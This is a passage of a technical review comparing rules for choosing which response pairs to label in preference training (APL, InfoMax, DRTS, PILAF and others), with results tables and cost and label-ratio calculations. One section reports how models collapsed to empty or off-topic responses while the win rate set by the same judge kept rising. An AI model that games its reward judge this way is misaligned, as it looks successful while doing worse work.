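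| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.925 ± 0.027 | 0.720 ± 0.019 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 0.439 ± 0.341 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.426 ± 0.224 | 0.615 ± 0.070 | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations and APL in 10. With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection led in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with the standard GPT-5, the model trained with APL ended up no better than it started. APL's one advantage with these judges was on harmlessness, where all three models gained slightly more benchmark accuracy with it than with random selection.

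### How a win rate can rise while a model gets worse

The win rates from the weaker judges are hard to interpret because a broken model can still score high. Oh and colleagues checked sixteen responses at intervals while training Gemma with Beaver's labels. The responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 200 steps ten of the sixteen were empty, and from step 500 all of them were. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 0.50 to above 0.70.

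This can happen because the same judge supplies the labels and determines the win rate. If a safety reward model scores an empty response above a slightly risky one, DPO makes short and empty responses more probable, which also raises the win rate. The benchmarks have correct answers that don't depend on the judge, so they can reveal the damage. In another collapsed run, Llama had learned from DeBERTa's labels to write text unrelated to the prompt. When asked what naphthalene does, it wrote about whether an election had been rigged.

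Unstable training also accounts for most of APL's leads. With DeBERTa as the judge on harmlessness, Gemma's win rate averaged 0.789 with random selection and 0.974 with APL. Two random runs at about 0.975 and one at about 0.42 would give the reported mean and standard deviation, so random selection may have matched APL in every run that didn't fail. In eight of the 27 combinations, at least one method's win rate had a standard deviation above 0.1, and APL led in seven of those eight. In the other 19, random selection led in 16, and APL led in the remaining three by 2 points or less.

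Avoiding failed runs would still be valuable, and Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make fragile training more stable. Their harmlessness results support this, since random selection lowered average accuracy by more than 9 points in three combinations, while APL never lowered it by much more than 2. But on UltraFeedback, each method lowered accuracy by more than 9 points in three combinations, so APL doesn't seem to prevent collapse in general. Using a better judge was more dependable, as no combination with a GPT-5 judge lost more than a tenth of a point.

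### Strong pretraining as an explanation

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to what modern models have already learned from web-scale text. These models can write many sensible responses to a prompt, so the pairs they generate are relevant and varied, and even a random pair is worth labelling. They also cite the LIMA hypothesis (named after a 2023 model) that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training mostly adjusts its style. If so, a small, fairly ordinary set of labels may be enough.

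The argument for random selection is that candidate pairs differ little in how much information their labels provide. If the average pair yields 0.20 bits and the best pairs yield 0.25, a perfect selection rule gains only 25% more information per label than random selection.

The UltraFeedback results with GPT-5 judges fit part of this explanation. Random selection raised Qwen2.5's win rate only from 0.50 to between 0.53 and 0.58, which left little room for any selection rule to show a benefit. On harmlessness, however, random selection with GPT-5-mini's labels took Qwen3 to 0.851. Qwen3 clearly learned a great deal from the labels, and the choice of pairs to label made a difference of 19 points.

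A difference that large is a problem for the explanation, because equally informative pairs should have produced a tie. APL seems to have picked pairs that were worse than average. Its selection of pairs with large margins could be responsible, since Yang and colleagues found that this did worse than random selection in a model with some preference training. Its prompt filter could also have done harm by concentrating the labels on a narrower range of requests. Oh and colleagues did not test the margin selection and the prompt filter separately.

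Other experiments with freshly generated responses also count against a general version of the argument. Asghari and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both drew their random pairs from the current model's responses and still found a benefit from selection. Asghari and colleagues used a model with nine billion parameters, more than any that Oh and colleagues trained. In Liu and colleagues' study, SEA stayed ahead at every model size, but the margin rule did not. A better pretrained model may therefore make the margin rule less useful without making all selection pointless.

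### How far the result extends

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. They describe it as uncertainty-based, but neither of its parts measures information gain. The result is good evidence against this rule, but much weaker evidence against rules that use an ensemble's disagreement or D-optimal design.

Shen and colleagues compared the rules in a toy experiment, using a simulated reward that depended on two numbers and had two peaks. Each rule chose 200 comparisons per round. The largest-margin rule compared extreme points with many others, which explored the range of rewards but risked comparisons with obvious outcomes. D-optimal design chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same one, which helped to place them on a common scale.

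Large differences in quality are not necessarily bad for training. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) found that pairs with large reward gaps trained models better than pairs with small ones when an oracle reward model supplied the gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got good results by selecting pairs for which an ensemble predicted large gaps. APL instead relies on the implicit reward of the model being trained, which may be a much poorer guide to quality.

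Having only three seeds matters more for some results than for others. For Qwen3 with Skywork as the judge on harmlessness, results vary so much between seeds that a difference would have to be about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Muldrew and colleagues' original gains were between 1 and 6 points, so this comparison could easily miss a gain of that size. Zhao and Jun could do 50 runs because they trained only a linear reward model, and 50 runs give a standard error about a quarter as large as three do. Repeating online DPO 50 times would take far more compute.

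With GPT-5 judges, results varied much less across seeds. APL's 19-point deficit with Qwen3 is about twenty times its standard error, and its 6-point deficit on UltraFeedback with the standard GPT-5 is about eleven times. More seeds would be very unlikely to turn either into a gain. Random selection also led in 16 of the 19 stable combinations. These share models and prompts, so they aren't independent, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a small real advantage for APL.

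A more serious limitation is that Oh and colleagues compared the selection methods only at the end of training. Without win rates at smaller budgets, we can't calculate a label ratio. APL could have learned faster at first and then lost its lead, as the margin rule did in Liu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o mini. The results count against using APL for a full training run of this length, but they don't rule out a saving in the first few hundred labels.

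None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen at 70 billion or more. Their explanation implies that larger models should benefit even less from selection. Lin and colleagues, whose largest model also had 7 billion parameters, report that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and they expect the same on very noisy data.

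### Null results for other rules

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the margin rule did well on one model and badly on another, and Das and colleagues' APO was also inconsistent across models and datasets. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because APO assumes a linear reward, and DPO's implicit reward isn't linear. Another reason may be that APO's candidates still came from the starting model.

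Studies of reward models also often find no gain over random selection. Gleave and Irving found none for the rules they tested, and BALD showed none on Reddit summaries. In Zhao and Jun's tests, D-optimal design stalled late. They attribute this to their version of the rule, which did not use the labels already collected to choose the next pairs.

In most of these studies, another rule beat random selection on the same data, usually the one the researchers had designed or adapted themselves. The margin rule beat random selection in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, but not consistently in later tests by four other groups. APO and D-optimal design also did worse when other researchers tested them than in the studies that first recommended them for preference data. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so a gain measured only by a rule's designers probably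 overstates what another team would get. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which was not their own, and this makes their null result for that rule more credible.

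## The case that the most informative pair is not the best training pair

A labelled pair can be both evidence about what annotators prefer and an example from which the language model learns. Expected information gain measures only its value as evidence. That may be enough when developers fit a reward model and use it to score other responses, but in DPO the labelled pairs are usually the whole training set. Some researchers therefore look for pairs in which one response is clearly better, even though the labels of such pairs are easy to predict and so carry little information.

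### Learning from the gap between two responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the quality gap between two responses (the delta) even when both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this in a toy setting where quality meant the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1.

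They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected responses from much larger models and used GPT-4o to judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and assumed that the larger model's response was always better. Average performance on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o's labels differed from the assumed preference for about a fifth of the pairs, but training on those labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

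A theorem about logistic regression suggests why this can work. A student model learns to prefer the answers of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the better and worse teacher's parameters with the true ones, and $\alpha_0$ the student's. Training moves the student towards one teacher and away from the other, and the useful part of this movement is

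$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.8, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. It is positive even though the student is better than both teachers, and it would be the same with teachers at −0.1 and −0.3, which are wrong more often than right. The student improves if this signal outweighs any teacher errors that reinforce the student's own, which is likely when there are many parameters.

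A larger quality gap between the two responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations and used GPT-4o to score the responses from 1 to 5. The student model's performance rose with the average score gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. In these pairs, both responses were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

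*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response limits what DPO can achieve, and that widening the gap between the two responses soon adds little. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the preferred responses came from a model much weaker than the student. But once those responses were about as good as the student's, better ones made little difference.

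### Nine selection rules in one pipeline

Melikidze and colleagues tested whether a selection rule could find pairs with large gaps, and compared such rules with rules that pick informative pairs. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model predicted the responses' rewards. A selection rule then picked two responses, and Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored them from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. The ensemble was trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

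Several of the rules use a lower and an upper bound on each reward, which are the ensemble's mean minus and plus a multiple $\beta$ of its standard deviation. A response's best-case probability of winning combines its own upper bound with its opponent's lower bound, and its worst-case probability does the reverse. The nine rules were:

- Random took any two of the thirty responses.
- UltraFeedback had the judge score four random responses, then paired the best with one of the other three.
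- MaxMin had the judge score all thirty, then paired the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always preferred the response of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters to that of the 0.6-billion version, and used no judge.
- InfoMax took the pair with the widest range between the worst-case and best-case probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) followed the usual procedure, but drew each response's reward at random from between its bounds instead of taking it from one ensemble member.
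- MaxMinLCB took the response with the best worst-case probability against its toughest opponent, and paired it with that opponent.
- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) drew random rewards and took the highest, then drew again and took the lowest.
- DeltaUCB took the pair in which one response had the highest best-case probability of beating the other.

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs of responses with large gaps in quality while still trying responses whose quality was uncertain. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap between two models' capabilities from the gap between two responses in a pair. DeltaQwen relies on the gap between models, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB look for large gaps in individual pairs.

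For each rule, the researchers used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter starting model of Tülu 3 on about 60,000 pairs. They averaged its scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2 for general response quality. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognize better responses. Before training, the average was 50.6 on the four benchmarks and 29.0 on RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the judge's mean scores for the selected responses.

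| Rule | Score of better response | Score of worse response | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
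| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The four rules with gaps above 1.5 gained at least 11 points on the benchmarks, and no other rule gained more than 5. AlpacaEval 2 contributed most of the difference, but on the other three benchmarks DRTS still gained an average of 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

A large quality gap is different from a large margin under DPO's implicit reward. Every pair's margin starts at zero, so the language model can still learn something new from a pair with an obvious winner. The large gaps here therefore don't contradict the benefit that Yang and colleagues found from small implicit margins.

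### Information-seeking against random selection

InfoMax and random selection used the same prompts, candidates, judge and number of labels, so comparing them directly tests the effect of seeking information. InfoMax scored 3.0 points lower than random selection on the benchmarks, where Melikidze and colleagues consider a difference of 0.8 significant. On RewardBench 2 it scored 1.9 points higher, just short of the 2 points they consider significant there.

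They repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts. Across all four sets, language models gained 1.2 to 2.0 points on the benchmarks with InfoMax, which seeks uncertainty, and 3.3 to 5.2 points with random selection. The results for reward models were mixed. On RewardBench 2, InfoMax beat random selection by 2 to 3 points on three sets and trailed it by 5 on the fourth.

The selected responses help explain this. Large, recent models nearly always scored well, so the ensemble's predictions for them had little uncertainty. Small, older models scored erratically, and InfoMax kept choosing their responses. DPO therefore trained on worse responses, with smaller gaps in quality between them, than it did under random selection. The results of DTS and MaxMinLCB suggest that small gaps alone can do harm. Both rules found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, and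 gained no more than 2.3 points.

InfoMax is only a rough measure of information. It adds up the uncertainty about two rewards, although a preference depends only on their difference. Suppose one ensemble member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 2. Both predict the same preference probability, so the information gain under BALD is zero. But each reward has a standard deviation of 1, so with $\beta = 1$ InfoMax's range for that probability runs from 0.27 to 0.95. Melikidze and colleagues penalize rewards that drift far from zero, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A rule based on how much the ensemble members disagree about the difference between the rewards might have done better.

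### What the one-sixth figure refers to

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better models than 60,000 pairs selected at random or by the UltraFeedback rule, InfoMax, DTS or MaxMinLCB. They also produced better models than the original UltraFeedback dataset. Melikidze and colleagues base their claim that one-sixth of the labelled data is enough on these results. The comparison leaves out MaxMin and DeltaQwen. DeltaQwen used no labels and did slightly better than both DRTS and DeltaUCB.

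Random selection may have reached its final score well before 60,000 labels, so using one-sixth of the data may mean a label ratio below 6. Random selection never reached the final scores of DRTS and DeltaUCB, so no ratio can be calculated for those scores. The saving was much smaller for reward models, where the new rules needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset without active selection, a ratio of about 1.5.

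Repeated runs provide stronger evidence of a benefit for language models than for reward models. Over five random seeds, DRTS gained 11.4 points on the benchmarks and DeltaUCB gained 10.1, still more than twice random selection's 4.6. Their average gains on RewardBench 2 were only 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as random selection's 27.8. Melikidze and colleagues had tuned the rules separately for the two kinds of test, so the repeated runs may have used settings that suited DPO better than reward model training.

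### Other prompts, training methods and response pools

The gains carried over to the three additional prompt sets, which contained 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 8.8 and 11.4 points on these sets, at least twice as much as random selection each time.

Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different losses. Switching to SimPO helped more than adopting a better selection rule. Random selection with SimPO gained 16.6 points, more than any rule gained with DPO. DRTS led random selection by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. DeltaUCB's lead fell from 7.4 points with DPO to less than 1 with either alternative. Results with SimPO had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, so the leads with SimPO could be chance. DRTS and DeltaUCB still approached their best scores with fewer labels under both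 alternatives.

InfoMax did especially badly with IPO, where the model's mathematics score fell from 75.8% to almost zero.

The gain from DRTS also depended on which models supplied the responses. In a test with DPO, it was 11.2 points with all thirty models, 7.3 with the fifteen smallest, 1.7 with the fifteen largest, and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest together. A rule that favors large gaps evidently needs some poor responses to choose from. Responses that all come from the model being trained may differ much less in quality, so it is uncertain how much DRTS would help in that case.

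### When the same model always wins

DeltaQwen's pairs trained the best language model under DPO but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest a more specific cause, which is that the preferred response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another. Any difference in the two models' styles then predicts the label. If a feature appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the preferred responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, the accuracy of predicting the label from that feature alone is

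$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Looking only for bullet points would identify the preferred response 75% of the time, and more data would not remove this shortcut. A pool of many models weakens it, because a model with a particular style sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

Curci and colleagues trained six models on pairs from the 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Three got worse, and the others improved much less than with data from many models, or not at all. A seventh model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, gained 4.8 points from data with many models and a judge, but lost 0.1 points on average with pairs from two models. These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who succeeded with a similar recipe on larger students. Adding more models without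 a judge recovered part of the loss for most students, so some of the original data's benefit came from variety rather than the labels.

### PILAF: sampling pairs that serve the policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a reward model or DPO learns from a pair, the size of the correction depends on $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta^*$ is the true reward difference and $\Delta$ the estimated one. But improving the language model's expected reward requires corrections proportional to $\Delta^* - \Delta$. If the true difference is 1 and the estimate is 0, the first expression is 0.23. If they are 4 and 3, it is only 0.03, although the error is the same.

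PILAF compensates by changing which responses the model generates. Half the time, it samples both from the current model. Otherwise it samples one response from an optimistic version of the model and one from a pessimistic version, which choose each token using the scores

$$(1+\beta)\,h - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the current and starting models give each possible next token. The optimistic version exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the pessimistic version partly reverses them.

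The exact theoretical version of the rule weights each pair by $1/(p(1-p))$, relative to how often the current model would produce it, where $p$ is the predicted preference probability. A pair at 0.9 therefore gets 2.8 times the weight of a pair at 0.5. D-optimal design multiplies by $p(1-p)$ instead, which favors pairs near 0.5. Feng and colleagues agree that a single label is most informative when two responses are similar in quality but differ in their gradients. But they aim to reduce errors in the directions that most affect the language model's performance, which does not require getting the most information from each label.

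Feng and colleagues tested PILAF by training Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with a reward model as the simulated annotator. In the second of two rounds of DPO, PILAF needed about 40% less training to reach the other methods' final rewards. The researchers count this as an equal saving in labels, which gives a label ratio of about 1.7. In the first round, the current and starting models are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling and saves nothing. Both rounds used all the prompts, so the combined saving would be about 20%.

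When the model was updated after every batch, PILAF ended with nearly the same reward as ordinary sampling (−4.88 versus −4.96) but stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 15.4 instead of 21.5. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. These figures also don't isolate the effect of selection, because PILAF generates different responses instead of choosing among the same candidates.

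### Information about the policy instead of the reward

Defenders of information gain can reply that these rules measured information about the wrong thing. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that collects food but doesn't know which foods its owner likes. Only two routes are short enough for the time it has. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so asking about either food can't help it choose a route. It needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

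Their rule finds the two plausibly best policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that would reveal most about that difference. In two simulated tasks where a robot had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal, the shortfall from the best policy after 20 questions was 2.4 and 2.2 with their rule, 13.3 and 17.2 with questions chosen for information gain about the whole reward, and 11.8 and 15 with random questions. Seeking information about the whole reward was thus worse than choosing at random. On a wider set of movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons, their rule was better on average but worse than random selection on a few.

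Other papers make similar changes to what a query should reveal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts learning the reward in every situation with a rule that skips situations the learner already avoids. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) treats reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same relevant behaviour, and uses queries only to resolve the remaining differences.

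*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) derives a criterion for choosing DPO pairs before any labels arrive. The criterion weights information by how much errors in each direction would reduce the trained model's performance. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds on the resulting performance shortfall, and its designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. The theory assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that DPO finds the best fit to the labels. Under these assumptions, a labelled pair affects training only through the information it provides, so the most informative pairs by this criterion are also the best for training.

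Practical training may be far from that ideal, and redefining the target can't fully explain the benefit of large gaps. A label can't provide more information about any target than there was uncertainty about the label beforehand. If one response has a 0.99 probability of winning, the limit is 0.08 bits, whether the target is the reward, the best policy or the difference between two policies. DPO can still learn from such a pair, as it did from pairs that nobody had judged.

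But a pair with a predictable label doesn't need an annotator. Developers can buy labels for informative pairs, fit a reward model to them, and use it to label pairs with large reward gaps for training. Asghari and colleagues train mostly on pairs for which their reward model predicts a large gap. This may be why seeking information helped in their system but hurt in the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, who trained the language model only on the pairs each rule selected.

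## What the gain is measured against and what selection costs

In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax did worse than random selection when they tested the trained language model, but slightly better when they tested a reward model trained on the same pairs. Researchers report the gains from active selection in four different ways, which explains part of the wider disagreement about it. Few of them report what the selection itself cost, and a rule that saves labels can still lose money if it needs enough extra computing.

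### Four yardsticks

Most studies compare two learning curves, which plot performance against the number of labels. The label ratio compares how many labels each curve needs to reach the same performance, and the performance gap is the difference in performance at the same number of labels. A team with a quality target will care more about the label ratio, and a team with a fixed number of labels will care more about the gap.

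Researchers also have to choose how to measure performance. Some measure a reward model's accuracy or log-likelihood on held-out labels, which takes less compute because they don't have to train a language model. Others measure the trained language model's win rate or benchmark scores, which are closer to what developers want.

Accuracy and log-likelihood can give different results. Melo and colleagues give the example of a pair on which all annotators prefer the same response. A reward model that gives this response a probability of 0.9 is no more accurate than one that gives it 0.6, but its log-likelihood is about −0.1 rather than −0.5. A selection rule that mainly made correct predictions more confident would therefore save labels when measured by log-likelihood but not by accuracy.

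A better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model either. Melikidze and colleagues considered using a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters as a judge. It scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the Qwen3 model they eventually used, but in early experiments, labels based on its scores made the fine-tuned language models significantly worse.

### Converting a gap into a label ratio

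A small gap in win rate can correspond to a large label ratio. Asghari and colleagues fit their win rates with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 0.5, and $b$ sets how quickly the shortfall from a perfect win rate shrinks. Moving along this curve from a win rate of $w_1$ to $w_2$ multiplies the number of labels by

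$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \left(\frac{1-w_1}{1-w_2}\right)^{1/b}$$

If $b$ is 0.1, going from 0.70 to 0.72 takes about twice as many labels, since $(0.30/0.28)^{10} \approx 2$. If random selection follows this curve and reaches 0.70 with as many labels as a selection rule uses to reach 0.72, one paper could report a two-point gain and another a twofold saving for the same result.

How many more labels a two-point gain takes depends heavily on the curve. Going from 0.70 to 0.72 takes 1.4 times the labels if $b$ is 0.2 and four times if it is 0.05. The same gain takes more labels at higher win rates. With $b$ at 0.1, going from 0.90 to 0.92 takes about nine times the labels. The formula assumes that a perfect win rate is possible, which it may not be when the judge is often unsure which response is better. If the highest possible win rate were 0.80, going from 0.70 to 0.72 with the same $b$ would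 also take about nine times the labels.

In Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, similar leads in points convert to very different label ratios. Their random-selection results imply a $b$ of about 0.56 for film reviews and 0.08 for summaries. With 512 labels, the margin rule led by 3 points on film reviews, which converts to a label ratio of about 1.4, and by 4 points on summaries, which converts to about 3.4.

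The larger ratio is also much less certain. The 4-point gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 1 and 7 points. On the same curve, that range corresponds to label ratios from 1.3 to 9. When the win rate under random selection rises slowly with more labels, a small error in the win rate produces a large error in the estimated saving.

The table puts the main studies on this scale where their data allow it:

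| Study | Measure of performance | Reported difference | Label ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Win rate | Under 20,000 labels against 200,000 | Over 10, including the gain from online training |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Win rate, best of 100 responses | About a tenth of 30,000 labels | About 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Win rate | Between a half and a fifth of the labels | 2 to 5 |
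| Melo and colleagues, Reddit | Log-likelihood | 33% fewer labels | 1.5 |
| Melo and colleagues, news | Log-likelihood | 68% fewer labels | 3.1 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, film reviews | Win rate | 3 points at 512 labels | About 1.4 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, summaries | Win rate | 4 points at 512 labels | About 3.4, very uncertain |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS | Four benchmarks | 8.1 points at 60,000 labels | None, as random selection never caught up |
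| Oh and colleagues | Win rate | From 37 points behind to 23 ahead | None, as they compared only finished models |

Some of the disagreement disappears on this scale. The few points of win rate that Muldrew and colleagues gained amount to about the same saving as the third to two-thirds of labels that Melo and colleagues saved. The tenfold results are still outliers, and so are the losses in Oh and colleagues' experiments, which cannot be converted into savings. Even in a shared column, the ratios are not fully comparable, because they refer to different measures of performance.

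### What selection adds to the computing

Oh and colleagues timed one full cycle of collecting labels and updating the model on an H200 graphics processor (GPU). The cycle took 180.93 seconds with APL and 8.95 seconds with random selection, so APL took 20.2 times as long. APL used the extra 172 seconds to generate more candidate responses and run the model again to compute the entropies and reward margins.

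Much of this may come from the prompt filter. In Muldrew and colleagues' version for summaries, the filter samples eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts to choose 128 pairs, or 512 responses per label. The margin rule alone needs 32 responses per label, and random selection needs two. The factor of 20.2 therefore applies to a rule that samples more responses than the one Muldrew and colleagues recommend.

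Generating candidate responses is often the largest part of the extra work in active selection, and the saving in labels may not make up for it. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, double Thompson sampling chose from 100 responses per prompt. It used a tenth as many labels as random selection but needed five times as many responses, about 300,000 instead of 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues' system generates thirty candidates for each pair it selects, so 10,000 pairs require 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. They state that their gains are mainly in annotation, not generation, and suggest choosing which models to query before generating any responses.

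Some label counts also leave out part of the judge's work. The judge scores thirty responses for each MaxMin pair and two for each pair selected by DRTS or at random, so a chart that counts finished pairs understates MaxMin's relative annotation work by a factor of fifteen.

Frequent updates add compute when each one starts from scratch. With $r$ equal rounds, retraining on all the labels gathered so far processes $(r+1)/2$ times as many examples as training once at the end. For Muldrew and colleagues' six rounds of 128 labels, that is 3.5 times as many examples, all run through a full language model.

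BAL-PM has 75 rounds, which makes the factor 38, but it retrains only small networks. The frozen language model processes the text once, before selection starts. This took a few hours on one A100 GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model and about four days for the two larger models. The 75 rounds of selection and retraining then took about a day.

Asghari and colleagues can't reuse stored features because their shared network keeps changing. But their online baseline also generates sixteen responses per prompt to train the language model, so choosing informative pairs adds only the computation needed to train and run the 100 small heads.

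### The break-even label ratio

Selection pays when the labels it saves are worth more than the computing and delay it adds. Let $N$ be the number of labels that random selection needs, $\rho$ the label ratio and $p$ the price of a label. Let $c_s$ and $c_r$ be the computing cost per label with selection and with random choice, and $D$ the cost of any delay. The condition is

$$\left(N - \frac{N}{\rho}\right)p \;>\; \frac{N}{\rho}\,c_s - N c_r + D$$

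If delay costs nothing, this simplifies to

$$\rho \;>\; \frac{p + c_s}{p + c_r}$$

When labels are very expensive, the right-hand side is close to 1, so almost any saving is worthwhile. When labels are free, the right-hand side equals the ratio of the computing costs.

If each cycle covers one batch of 64 labels and the GPU costs $3 an hour, Oh and colleagues' timings imply computing costs of about 0.24 cents per label for APL and about 0.01 cents for random selection.

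Label prices vary far more. In slides presenting BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues put the cost of 100,000 preference labels at anywhere from hundreds to millions of dollars, and note that labels in specialized fields such as medicine cost more. Gleave and Irving estimate that a crowd worker takes five minutes per comparison, which comes to $1.25 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. The GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents a pair if they covered all 272,000 prompts in the published data.

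| Source of labels | Price per label | Break-even label ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, at $1 million per 100,000 | $10 | 1.0002 |
| Crowd workers, five minutes at $15 an hour | $1.25 | 1.002 |
| GPT-4o, at the Tülu 3 price | $0.04 | 1.06 |
| Cheapest labels, at $200 per 100,000 | $0.002 | 2.1 |
| A small reward model, treated as free | $0 | 20.2 |

Oh and colleagues argue that a twentyfold overhead makes even marginal gains hard to justify. That is true when labels are free, but crowd workers are paid, and a selection rule as slow as APL would recover its computing cost by saving one in 500 of their labels. APL usually saved no labels, which is a stronger objection to it than its overhead.

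By the same calculation, BAL-PM would save far more on labels than it would spend on computing. On the Reddit data it selected about 24,000 labels where random selection would have needed about 36,000, a saving of $15,000 at $1.25 each. Even with the largest language model, five days on an A100 would cost about $240 at an assumed $2 an hour. But the 33,083 extra labels used for tuning and early stopping would cost about $41,000 at the same price per label, so a team that had to buy them just to make selection work would lose money.

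### When the annotator is a cheap model

The financial case for active selection is weakest when a model supplies the labels cheaply. Most of the experiments used models as annotators, and labeling with even a large model can cost little compared with generating the candidate responses. Melikidze and colleagues' 235-billion-parameter judge processed about 12,000 samples an hour once they stopped it from writing out its reasoning, so 60,000 would take about five hours. Generating thirty responses to each of 60,000 prompts, some with a 671-billion-parameter model, takes much more computation. A developer who only wanted to learn that judge's preferences could have it label more random pairs instead.

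These experiments can still be useful as simulations of expensive human labels. The relevant price is then what people would charge, and the savings are worth money only if they carry over to human labelling. The price of labels from commercial models falls somewhere in between. Muldrew and colleagues limited how often they tested their models because GPT-4 was costly, and each test used 1,024 of its judgements, eight times as many as a round of labelling.

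### Waiting for labels

Random pairs from a fixed model can all go to annotators on the first day. With active selection, each batch can be chosen only after the previous one is labeled, so the number of rounds matters as well as the number of labels. Asghari and colleagues' method would need 313 batches of 64 to collect 20,000 labels. The total wait would be about 13 days around the clock if annotators returned each batch in an hour, and more than ten months if they took a day. Their online baseline with random pairs has the same delay, so the delay comes from updating the model after every batch rather than from selection itself.

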